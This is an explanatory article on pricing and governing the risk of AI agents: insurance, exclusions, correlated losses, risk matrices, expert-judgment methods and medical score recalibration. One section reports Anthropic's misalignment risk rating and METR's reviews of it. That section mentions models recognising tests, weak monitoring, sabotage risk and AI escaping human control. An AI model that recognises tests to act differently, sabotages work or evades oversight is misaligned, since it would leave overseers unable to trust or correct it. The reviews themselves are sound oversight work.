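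The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers have a financial reason to reduce risk and can require clients to take specific steps. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy for ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents, covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations. The standard has 50 requirements, and traditional insurers back the policy.

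To earn an AIUC-1 certificate, an agent must reach set scores in standardised tests. Testers repeat the tests every quarter, and AIUC revises the standard just as often. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. For hallucinations, AIUC-1 requires third-party tests and specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources. NIST's AI risk framework recommends safeguards but is voluntary. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and leaves organisations to define their own checks. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has only a general rule about invalid outputs.

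The report discloses a conflict of interest, since three of its authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. AIUC has reason to make its standard effective, because weak certificates would lead to claims, but it also gains from certifying more agents. A certificate justifies a lower premium only if certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than others, and there are too few claims to show whether they do.

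Other sellers plan to rely on monitoring. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to watch every agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) explores how to turn records of agents' behaviour into the loss estimates needed for an insurance contract.

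Insurers and researchers acknowledge the lack of data. Rooprai and Saini reported in August 2026 that agent losses are hard to price because there are so few past claims. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that cyber insurance also grew with the help of scenarios and stress tests before it had a long claims history, and expects claims to refine agent insurance prices later. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful that claims data will catch up with agents' abilities, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

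In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). From 2023 to 2025, AIUC's index of public AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues call these data too noisy for strong conclusions, but they see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. If so, an insurer that multiplies the falling frequency by an old average severity could set the premium too low.

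### What the policies leave out

Most companies that use AI agents don't have an insurance policy written for agent risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to this risk is in "silent" cover, older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers have collected no premium specifically for this risk, and clients can't be sure a claim will succeed.

Some insurers are removing the ambiguity by excluding AI losses from their policies. Since January 2026, a standard form from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, has let them exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. The standard definition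 of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that creates content, so it does not distinguish a chatbot from an agent that moves money.

AI cover is disappearing faster from some types of policy than from others. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company, which aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, could benefit from that concern. But Rooprai and Saini found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions.

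A general liability exclusion would hardly affect the invoice company, because its losses are financial. Its crime and cyber policies matter more. If a forged invoice fools the agent, the insurer may dispute whether the crime policy applies, because it was written with deceived employees in mind. If the agent misreads a genuine invoice, no one has committed a crime. A cyber policy may not help either, since many require a security event and the agent used access the company gave it. The company should ask its insurer about these cases before relying on either policy.

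### When many clients run the same model

An insurer's losses normally become more predictable as it adds clients, because some clients' good years offset others' bad years. Adding clients helps less if their losses are correlated. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for the models on which companies build agents. An error in one model could affect thousands of clients at once.

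Suppose that each client's yearly losses have variance V and that any two clients' losses have correlation r. The variance of the average loss across N clients is:

V × [r + (1 − r) / N]

Adding clients shrinks only the second term. However many clients the insurer has, a variance of r × V remains.

The invoice agent's prior shows how large this remainder can be. In one version, each client's agent has an unknown rate drawn independently from the company's prior. In the other, all clients run the same agent and share one unknown rate, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the standard deviation of the insurer's total claims as a share of expected claims.

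| Number of clients | Separate rates | One shared rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 71% |

If the 1,000 clients have separate rates, claims will almost certainly stay close to the expected $80 million, but if they share one rate, there is about a 9% chance that claims will exceed $160 million. The modest loading reasonable for one ambiguous policy would be far too small for a group of clients who share a rate.

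The insurer can at least estimate a shared rate quickly. If 100 clients each process 100,000 invoices in the first year, the insurer has data on 10 million invoices and the credibility weight reaches 0.99. The insurer can then correct the premium, provided the model doesn't change.

Events that hit many clients at once are harder to learn about from claims. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update causes five lost payments at each of 1,000 clients. This adds only $2,000 to each client's expected yearly loss, but if it happened, the insurer would owe $200 million at once. Twenty years of claims would have an 82% chance of containing no such event, and an insurer that gave that record full credibility would conclude that the danger didn't exist. The nuclear actuaries' method suits this problem better because ordinary losses change the price quickly, while a long absence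 of catastrophes changes it slowly.

Losses across clients are less correlated because providers run several families of models, which can fail in different ways, and many developers keep a second provider ready. Trout and colleagues judge that the risk of losses across many clients is currently low or manageable, but expect it to grow as companies depend more on the same models and give agents more important work.

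For now, insurers rely mainly on exclusions and low caps. Limits on AI policies reach about $50 million, and Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. They expect private insurers to provide almost no cover for AI disasters costing more than $50 billion, and suggest government support and an insurance fund owned by the model developers. Nuclear operators already share the cost of a large accident. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a second layer of cover provides about $15 billion. After an accident at any of the 95 reactors in the scheme, operators may have to contribute up to $158 million for each reactor they run.

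Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. This exclusion protects the insurer from correlated claims, but it could remove much of what clients want to insure. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the cause might be the model, the company's settings or both, and it may be impossible to tell without detailed logs. Before signing, the company should ask which of these causes the policy covers and who must prove the cause of a loss.

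## Deciding with a score that has not been tested

The invoice company has a prior for the agent's rate of unrecoverable payments, with a mean of 2 per 100,000 invoices, but no record to test it against. The company still has to decide whether to let the agent pay invoices.

### Setting a limit

Experts on agents can estimate the loss rate, but the company has to choose how high a rate it will accept. Suppose the agent saves $120,000 per 100,000 invoices (about a year's work), after allowing for the mistakes staff would have made. Each lost payment costs $40,000, so the agent breaks even at 3 losses per 100,000 invoices, and the company makes that its limit.

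The prior's mean, 2, passes. But the prior is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, so the chance that the true rate is above x is e^(−x) × (1 + x). For x = 3, this is about 20%.

A company that cares only about average profit can ignore the 20%, because the agent's expected gain is $40,000 a year. But if the true rate is above 3, its expected value is about 4.25, and the agent would cost the company about $50,000 a year. A company that can't absorb such a loss, or that has promised a customer to stay within the limit, needs a stricter rule. It might require a 90% chance that the rate is 3 or lower. The agent fails that test, because the prior gives a 10% chance that the rate is above 3.9. The company should choose the rule before it sees the estimate. Otherwise, someone who wants the agent deployed can pick whichever rule it passes.

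Correcting for overconfidence makes a large difference here. The gamma prior matched to the panel's original range of 0.76 to 2.2 gives only a 0.2% chance of a rate above 3.

Some limits needn't depend on a risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessments with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however low its estimated risk. They think such guarantees are hard to give for AI models because nobody fully understands how the models work. The company can instead rely on a guarantee from outside the model, for example by having the bank refuse any payment to an account added in the past week.

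### Deploy, refuse, restrict or pilot

Deploying the agent without further checks makes sense if the company can afford a few lost payments and can switch the agent off quickly. Refusing to deploy it avoids those losses but gives up the expected gain and produces no records, so the company may face the same decision next year with the same prior.

A restriction lowers the rate itself. If a second staff check stopped half of the payments that would otherwise be lost, the agent would exceed the limit only if its present rate is above 6, which has a 1.7% chance of being true. The check would also save an expected $40,000 a year, so it would be worth adding on financial grounds if it costs less than that. However, the estimate that it would stop half of the losses is another expert judgment, and a forgery good enough to fool the first checker may also fool the second.

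A limited pilot would help the company estimate the true rate. Knowing that rate exactly would change the decision only if it is above 3, which has a 20% chance, and would then save about $50,000 a year. Even perfect knowledge is therefore worth only about $10,000 per year of use to a company that cares about average profit. A pilot would need about 58,000 invoices without a loss to bring the chance of exceeding the limit below 5%, and under the prior there is a 40% chance of this happening. The company could restrict the pilot to small invoices to keep any loss small, but a good result would not carry over to large ones because criminals may put more work into those.

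For this agent, the second check looks like the best choice if it is cheap enough. The company loses little by starting slowly, so it can begin on a small scale with the check in place.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations would use a *risk matrix* instead of a distribution. This is a grid of frequency bands against severity bands, with a rating in each cell. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

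The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the company's matrix counts 1 to 10 losses per 100,000 invoices as Medium frequency and $10,000 to $100,000 per loss as Medium severity. It rates a risk Medium overall if both are Medium, and Low if either is Low.

| Risk | Losses per 100,000 invoices | Average loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss per 100,000 invoices |
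|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices | 0.9 (Low) | $90,000 (Medium) | Low | $81,000 |
| Duplicate payments | 1.2 (Medium) | $12,000 (Medium) | Medium | $14,400 |

A company that followed the matrix would deal with duplicate payments first, although forged invoices cost it more than five times as much.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent losses are usually small and rare ones large. In one of his examples, probability and severity are measured on scales from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A two-by-two grid split at 0.5 then rates some risks Medium and others Low, but every Medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so choosing at random would be better than using the ratings. Payment losses probably follow a similar pattern, since small errors are common and large frauds are rare. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously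 rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

The bands can also hide whether an agent is within the company's limit. An agent with 1.1 losses per 100,000 and one with 9 both have a Medium frequency, but only the first is within the limit of 3. AIVSS severity bands don't help either, because their edges don't correspond to any rate of loss. A company that wants to keep a matrix should at least put a band edge at its limit and record the estimates behind each rating.

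### The dispute over false precision

Critics often object that numbers like the 20% look like measurements when they are opinions. The 20% depends on a correction factor for overconfidence that could reasonably be anywhere from about 1.2 to 7. With a lognormal curve around the panel's central estimate, the chance of exceeding the limit could be anywhere from 2% to 35% over that range. Even with the company's factor of 2.44, the lognormal gives 14% while the gamma gives 20%. The company should therefore be no more precise than "about one in five", and it shouldn't choose one agent over another because one scores 18% and the other 22%.

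The usual reply is that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgment. A manager who deploys the agent is betting that it will lose no more than 3 payments per 100,000, or that exceeding this limit won't matter much. If the manager just calls the risk "acceptable", nobody can later check that bet against the record.

The reply is a good reason to state a number, but not to let that number settle the decision. A company might reasonably deploy the agent if the risk were 2% and refuse it if the risk were 35%. When the plausible range includes both, a choice that is easy to reverse is safer than one that depends on the exact figure.

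### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities for a different reason: they mix randomness with ignorance. In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. This person might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen. But only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Up to four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 is due to ignorance.

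An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that something will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). Experts could give the same 20% probability that an agent's loss rate is above 3 in very different situations:

| Agent | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
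|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| New | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 5% | 80% |

The new agent's low Belief and high Plausibility mean that there is little evidence for or against an excessive rate. Since ignorance accounts for most of the total, the company could learn a lot from a pilot. For the well-studied agent, the experts think they already have the evidence they need, so the company would do better to decide now or add a restriction.

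To get these numbers, Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. An analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable can multiply C and N by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance.

Combining experts' judgments is harder. Lohn uses an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The same figures could describe how certain they are that the invoice agent exceeds its limit. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to the agent staying within its limit, they agree that it exceeds the limit with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and that it doesn't with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the other weights to total 1, while *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance.

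| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two answers can give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but the invoice panel discussed the same material. For such cases, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which works roughly like an average. If the experts are 30% reliable, it gives a Belief of 5.2% and a Plausibility of 75%.

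Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results. The formula for probability can too, since it would give an outcome a probability of 100% if an expert had 1% certainty for it and none against it.

A more serious drawback is that these numbers are hard to prove wrong. The company can check whether a set of probabilities is calibrated, but it is unclear what record of outcomes would refute a Belief of 5% with a Plausibility of 80%. Lohn considers accuracy less important than thinking and communicating clearly about risk.

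Lohn's criticism also applies less to the company's prior than to a single probability, because the prior already separates ignorance about the rate from chance variation in the number of losses. Lohn objects that distributions impose structure the evidence rarely justifies, and the gap between 14% and 20% is a small example. The two extra questions are worth asking, and the company could record the answers next to the prior.

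### An outside review of a "low" rating

AI developers make similar decisions with much more at stake. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* as "low" for the models it had on 15 July. Misalignment means that an AI acts on aims its developer did not intend. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's rating had been "very low" in February, and the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

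Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states likelihoods in words. For example, it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely". Two of the four supporting arguments conclude that it is "unlikely", and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. If all four relied on the behaviour of models that could recognise a test, one flaw would weaken them all. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

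In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

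How long a low rating lasts depends on the reason for it. Limited capability no longer justifies a low rating once a developer trains a much more capable model, but a safeguard that works might also work on the next model. For the same reason, the invoice company has grounds to prefer a payment limit at the bank over hoping that its agent will remain too limited to do much damage.

The review was also not an independent measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and say it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

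METR has twice accepted a risk rating while doubting the case for it. In a March review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents, but such a short record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim about the risk of models automating AI research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence.

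Such disputes can arise even when the threshold is clear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer therefore needs to decide beforehand what it will do if it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The invoice company's 90% rule does this by counting doubt against the agent.

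### What to publish with a score

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. The invoice agent's risk is much easier to measure, but a bare "2 per 100,000" would be almost as hard to judge. The company could publish this record with it:

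| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Question | How many payments per 100,000 invoices, with the agent's present permissions, go to the wrong party and remain unrecovered after 90 days? |
| Experts | A payment-fraud investigator, a disputes clerk and an engineer, none employed by the vendor. Five of the panel's ten test ranges missed the true value. |
| Ranges | Individual: 0.5 to 1.4, 0.8 to 2.0 and 1.1 to 3.8. Combined: 0.76 to 2.2. Widened for overconfidence: 0.35 to 4.7. |
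| Exposure unit | Invoices the agent has processed |
| Expiry date | Six months from now, or earlier if the model, the permissions or the staff check changes |
| Evidence that would change the score | For example, three losses in the first 50,000 invoices, after which a rate above 3 would be more likely than not |

The individual ranges matter because the panel's original concern about high rates came almost entirely from the third expert, and a reader who saw only the combined range would not know whose reasons to examine.

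Some evidence may have to stay private. Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The invoice company may not want to publish the forgeries that fooled its agent, since criminals could copy them, but it can state how many forgeries it tested the agent on and how many the agent paid.

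## Medical scores: how expert weights were tested and replaced

If the invoice company deploys its agent, it will eventually have outcomes to compare with its estimates and will have to decide how much of the original score to keep. Intensive care doctors have made that decision several times. Researchers can test an intensive care score within a few years because enough patients die and hospitals record deaths reliably. The best-known score, APACHE, began in 1981 with points that a group of clinicians had agreed on. Ten years later, its developers replaced those points with weights fitted to 17,440 admissions.

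### APACHE, from clinicians' points to regression

APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) rates how ill patients are when they enter intensive care, so that researchers can compare hospitals with different patients. Two of its developers, Wagner and Draper (1984), describe the early versions in *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement*. Experienced clinicians chose 34 measurements, such as heart rate and blood sodium, and set the points for each abnormal value. A breathing rate of 12 to 24 breaths a minute gets 0 points, 35 to 49 gets 3, and 50 or more gets 4. The score adds up the points for the worst values in the first 24 hours and treats any measurement that wasn't taken as normal.

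In early tests on 805 admissions to two hospitals, patients with higher scores were more likely to die. But the score was too complex and slow for routine use (Soares and Dongelmans, 2017, *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?*). For APACHE II, the developers kept 12 of the 34 measurements and added points for age and severe chronic illness. They chose the 12 by clinical judgment, favouring objective measurements that hospitals take anyway, and barely changed their points. The shorter score predicted survival slightly better than the original, although the points for age may explain part of the gain.

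APACHE II also introduced a probability of death. The developers used *logistic regression*, which fits an equation of this form to the outcomes:

- Y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …
- Probability of death = e^Y / (1 + e^Y)

Here Y is the logarithm of the odds of death, the x's are the patient's score and diagnosis, the b's are the fitted weights, and b₀ is the *intercept*, which raises or lowers everyone's risk together. Clinicians still set the points, but the formula for converting them into a risk was fitted to data. APACHE III also used regression to select the variables and set the points.

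| Version | Variables | Source of the points | Admissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE (1981) | 34 | Clinicians | 805 in 2 hospitals | Higher scores went with more deaths |
| APACHE II (1985) | 17 | Clinicians | 5,815 in 13 hospitals | Slightly better than APACHE |
| APACHE III (1991) | 26 | Regression | 17,440 in 40 hospitals | 0.90 |
| APACHE IV (2006) | 142, mostly diagnoses | Regression | 110,558 in 45 hospitals | 0.88 |

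The last two accuracy figures, from the abstracts of *The APACHE III prognostic system* (1991) and *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006), measure how well the score ranks patients, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. They aren't evidence that accuracy fell, because the two papers studied different patients. Sakr and colleagues compared several scores on the same patients in one surgical unit. APACHE II, which uses expert points, reached 0.80, while SAPS II and SAPS 3, two other scores with fitted weights, reached 0.83 and 0.84.

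Replacing the experts' weights thus brought a small gain, which fits Dawes's finding that crude weights often rank cases nearly as well as fitted ones. The regression also left the balance of the score almost unchanged. *Performance of the ICU* (Moreno, 1997) lists the maximum points for each part. In APACHE II, physiological measurements make up 60 of the 71 possible points, age 6 and chronic illness 5. In APACHE III, they make up 252, 24 and 23 of 299. Physiology accounts for about 84% of the points in both versions, and age and chronic illness split the rest almost evenly. Maximum points are only a rough guide to how much each part matters, but the clinicians seem to have judged the proportions well.

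Data made more difference to the probabilities. The same score means a different risk of death for a drug overdose than for septic shock, so APACHE III has a separate equation for each of 78 diagnoses. No panel could have estimated all of those reliably. The equations also go out of date. When the APACHE IV developers applied 7- and 14-year-old versions of APACHE III to patients from 2002 and 2003, both still ranked patients about as well as before but predicted too many deaths, and the older version was further off. Keegan, Gajic and Afessa (2011), in *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit*, suggest that such scores may need updating every four years.

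Moreno explains that experts still usually draw up the list of candidate variables, which developers then shorten using both regression and clinical judgment. Developers also have to judge how easily someone could manipulate a variable. After New York State began evaluating the performance of heart surgeons, the share of patients with reported congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Surgeons' results look better when their patients are recorded as sicker. A vendor that rates its own agent's safeguards has a similar incentive.

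### SOFA and its revision after 30 years

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) relied on consensus for much longer. A European working group drew it up at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It scores the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 points each, so all six have the same maximum weight. The group wanted to describe how a patient's organs were failing from day to day, and predicting death was a secondary use.

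The revision, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025. *The upcoming SOFA 2.0 score* describes three sources of evidence: Delphi rounds with an international panel, systematic reviews of published research, and tests on hospital databases. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* reports that the databases held more than three million admissions. The developers kept the six organs and the scale from 0 to 4, but moved the cut-offs between points to match death rates. They also added newer drugs and devices that support failing organs, and substitutes for measurements a hospital can't make (*Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* lists the changes).

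*Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that discrimination for deaths in intensive care rose only from 0.77 with SOFA to 0.79 with SOFA-2. That is a small improvement in prediction for a revision that used data from three million admissions. But the main problem with the old score was that it described the treatments of the 1990s, and fixing that required clinicians' judgment as much as data.

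Whether the weights come from expert consensus or a large database, someone still has to choose which outcome the score predicts. The number of deaths recorded in intensive care depends partly on when a hospital moves dying patients to another ward, so many trials count all deaths within 28 or 30 days. The invoice company's 90-day limit serves the same purpose.

### Testing a score against outcomes

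Researchers usually measure discrimination with a receiver operating characteristic (*ROC*) curve. They calculate the share of patients who died and the share of survivors who scored above each possible cut-off, then plot the first share against the second. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Medical papers also call this area the C index.

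For calibration, researchers fit another logistic regression, with the predicted risk as the only input:

log odds of death = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

If the predictions are right, the *calibration intercept* a is 0 and the *calibration slope* b is 1. A negative intercept, usually estimated with the slope fixed at 1, means the predictions are too high overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high predictions too high and low predictions too low.

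Suppose a score predicts exactly twice the true risk in each of three groups:

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Risk after adjusting the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 2% | 12 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 300 | 10% | 30 | 15 | 4.5% |
| High | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 | 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 8.2% | 82 | 41 | 4.1% |

Pairing each of the 41 patients who died with each of the 959 survivors gives 39,319 pairs. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 67% of them, and the two were tied in 24%. The area under the curve is therefore 0.67 + 0.24/2 = 0.79, the same as for SOFA-2. Halving every prediction would not change the area, so a developer who reported only that figure would not notice that the score predicts twice as many deaths as occur.

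The calibration intercept does reveal the error. It is about −0.85, which means the odds of death were only 0.43 times as high as predicted. Multiplying everyone's predicted odds by 0.43 gives the risks in the last column, which add up to 41 deaths and are close to the true risks of 1%, 5% and 20%.

These tests are most informative on patients whose data were not used to fit the score. The APACHE IV developers fitted their equation to 60% of the patients and tested it on the other 40%. A harder test uses patients from other hospitals or later years. Keegan and colleagues cite a study of SAPS 3 in 28,357 patients from 147 Italian units. The score discriminated well but was poorly calibrated, which is common when a score is used in a new place.

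But a mismatch between predicted and actual deaths can have several causes. In *Severity of illness* (1991), Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues applied APACHE II to 613 patients in a surgical unit at the Cleveland Clinic. It predicted 140 deaths, but 96 patients died. Most of the error came from patients with predicted risks below 30%, among whom APACHE II predicted 52 deaths and 21 occurred. Halving the predicted odds of death in every risk band would have lowered the predicted total to about 93, so this simple adjustment would have corrected most of the error.

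But Lockrem and colleagues were using the score to judge the quality of care, and on that reading, fewer deaths than predicted meant that care had saved lives. The equation was also based on patients from 1979 to 1982, and treatment had probably improved everywhere since then. We can't tell these explanations apart from the totals alone. If each hospital adjusted the score to its own death rate, every hospital would look average, and the comparison would be useless. A company that wants to compare its agent with other companies' agents should likewise keep the unadjusted score as well as its adjusted one.

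### How much of the score to change

The guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats an older rule that researchers should measure a score's performance on new data before they update it. Updates range from a single new number to an entirely new score. The table shows how many numbers each kind of update would require for a score with ten factors.

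| Update | Numbers to estimate | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | 1 | The ranking holds up, but harm is more or less common than predicted |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | 2 | The predictions are also too extreme or too moderate |
| Refit the weights | 11 | Some factors matter much more or less than the score assumes |
| Rebuild the score | More than 11 | Important factors are missing, or the system or outcome has changed |

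Adjusting the intercept is enough when only the frequency of the outcome differs. *A Return-to-Work Prognostic Model for Orthopaedic Trauma Patients (WORRK)* adjusted only the intercept when extending its score to new periods, because the share of patients still off work differs at 3, 12 and 24 months. For harms as rare as 2 per 100,000, odds and probabilities are practically equal, so this adjustment multiplies every rate by the same factor. Estimating that factor precisely still takes a fair number of incidents. After 10 incidents, its 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to 1.8 times it, and after 100, from about 0.8 to 1.2 times.

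Adjusting the slope takes more data. In the example with 1,000 patients, the best estimate of the slope is 0.91, but with only 41 deaths its 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.17. That evidence doesn't justify changing the slope.

A model of the chance of having a baby through IVF shows how the first three options differ in practice. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives the weights after each kind of update. Adjusting the intercept alone moved it only from −0.995 to −0.983, so the average prediction was already about right. Adjusting the slope as well multiplied every weight by about 0.74, because the original predictions were too extreme. Refitting changed each weight separately, which adjusting the intercept and slope cannot do. The weight for injecting sperm directly into the egg, compared with ordinary IVF, fell from 0.216 to −0.006, so its apparent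 advantage disappeared.

An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per weight before refitting a score, or about 100 incidents for a score with ten factors. Statisticians now have formulas that often give a higher minimum. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested several ways to update a score repeatedly. All of them were better than leaving the score unchanged, but refitting never did better than adjusting the intercept or the intercept and slope, and it often needed much more data to do as well.

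Researchers can use statistical tests to decide how much to change an existing score. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes one way to do this, the *closed testing procedure*. Researchers first check whether a fully refitted score fits the new data significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, they keep the original. If it does, they compare the refitted score with the simpler updates in turn and choose the first one that fits about as well. With few incidents, they will usually keep the original score, which may only mean that there is too little evidence to reject it.

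A rebuilt score has to be tested again. According to *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, even adding new factors to a model creates a new one, which needs its own test on patients whose data weren't used to build it.

### Hundreds of COVID-19 models, eight of them usable

A score built from outcome data can still be bad. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, researchers rushed to build models to predict who had the disease and who would die of it. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) tracked these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a *BMJ* review they updated until 2022. By April 2020 they had found 66. They rated every one at high or unclear *risk of bias*, meaning that flaws in the data or analysis had probably made it look better than it was, and they recommended none.

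The final version of the review covers studies up to February 2021. It includes 381 new prognostic models and 225 tests of existing ones on other patients. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of these 606 entries (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only eight models, about 2% of the new ones, combined a low risk of bias with adequate performance, and the reviewers still wanted further tests of those eight.

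The most common problem was too little data, which affected 67% of the entries. The median new model used 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome. With so few events, a model built by trying many variables will fit chance patterns. Only 26% of the entries came with a plot comparing predicted and observed risks, so for most models readers could not tell whether about 30% of patients given a 30% risk had the outcome. Some researchers also left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. The full equation was missing for 79% of the new models, which makes them hard for others to test.

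The published accuracy still looked excellent, with a median area under the curve of 0.81 and a perfect 1 for some models. In the 22 outside tests with a low risk of bias, the area under the curve ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. All 22 came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such a drop is expected from models fitted to small samples.

NEWS2, a general warning score that predates the pandemic and uses simple bedside observations such as breathing rate and temperature, was one of the two best models in that study at predicting which patients would get worse. The other, Carr's model, added age and laboratory results to NEWS2. A third usable model, PRIEST, also built on NEWS2. Wynants and colleagues advise developers to choose variables from earlier research and expert opinion instead of from the data alone, especially when the sample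 is small. They add that updating an existing model takes less data than building a new one and usually gives more reliable results.

The four QCovid models, built on data from millions of people in the UK, were among the good ones, but they underestimated the risk for high-risk patients until their developers recalibrated them. Vaccines and new variants then changed the risks. Wynants and colleagues expect such changes to affect calibration more than ranking, as happened with APACHE.

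### When a correct score looks wrong

Recalibration assumes that the outcomes show what would have happened anyway. In a hospital they often don't, because doctors act on the score.

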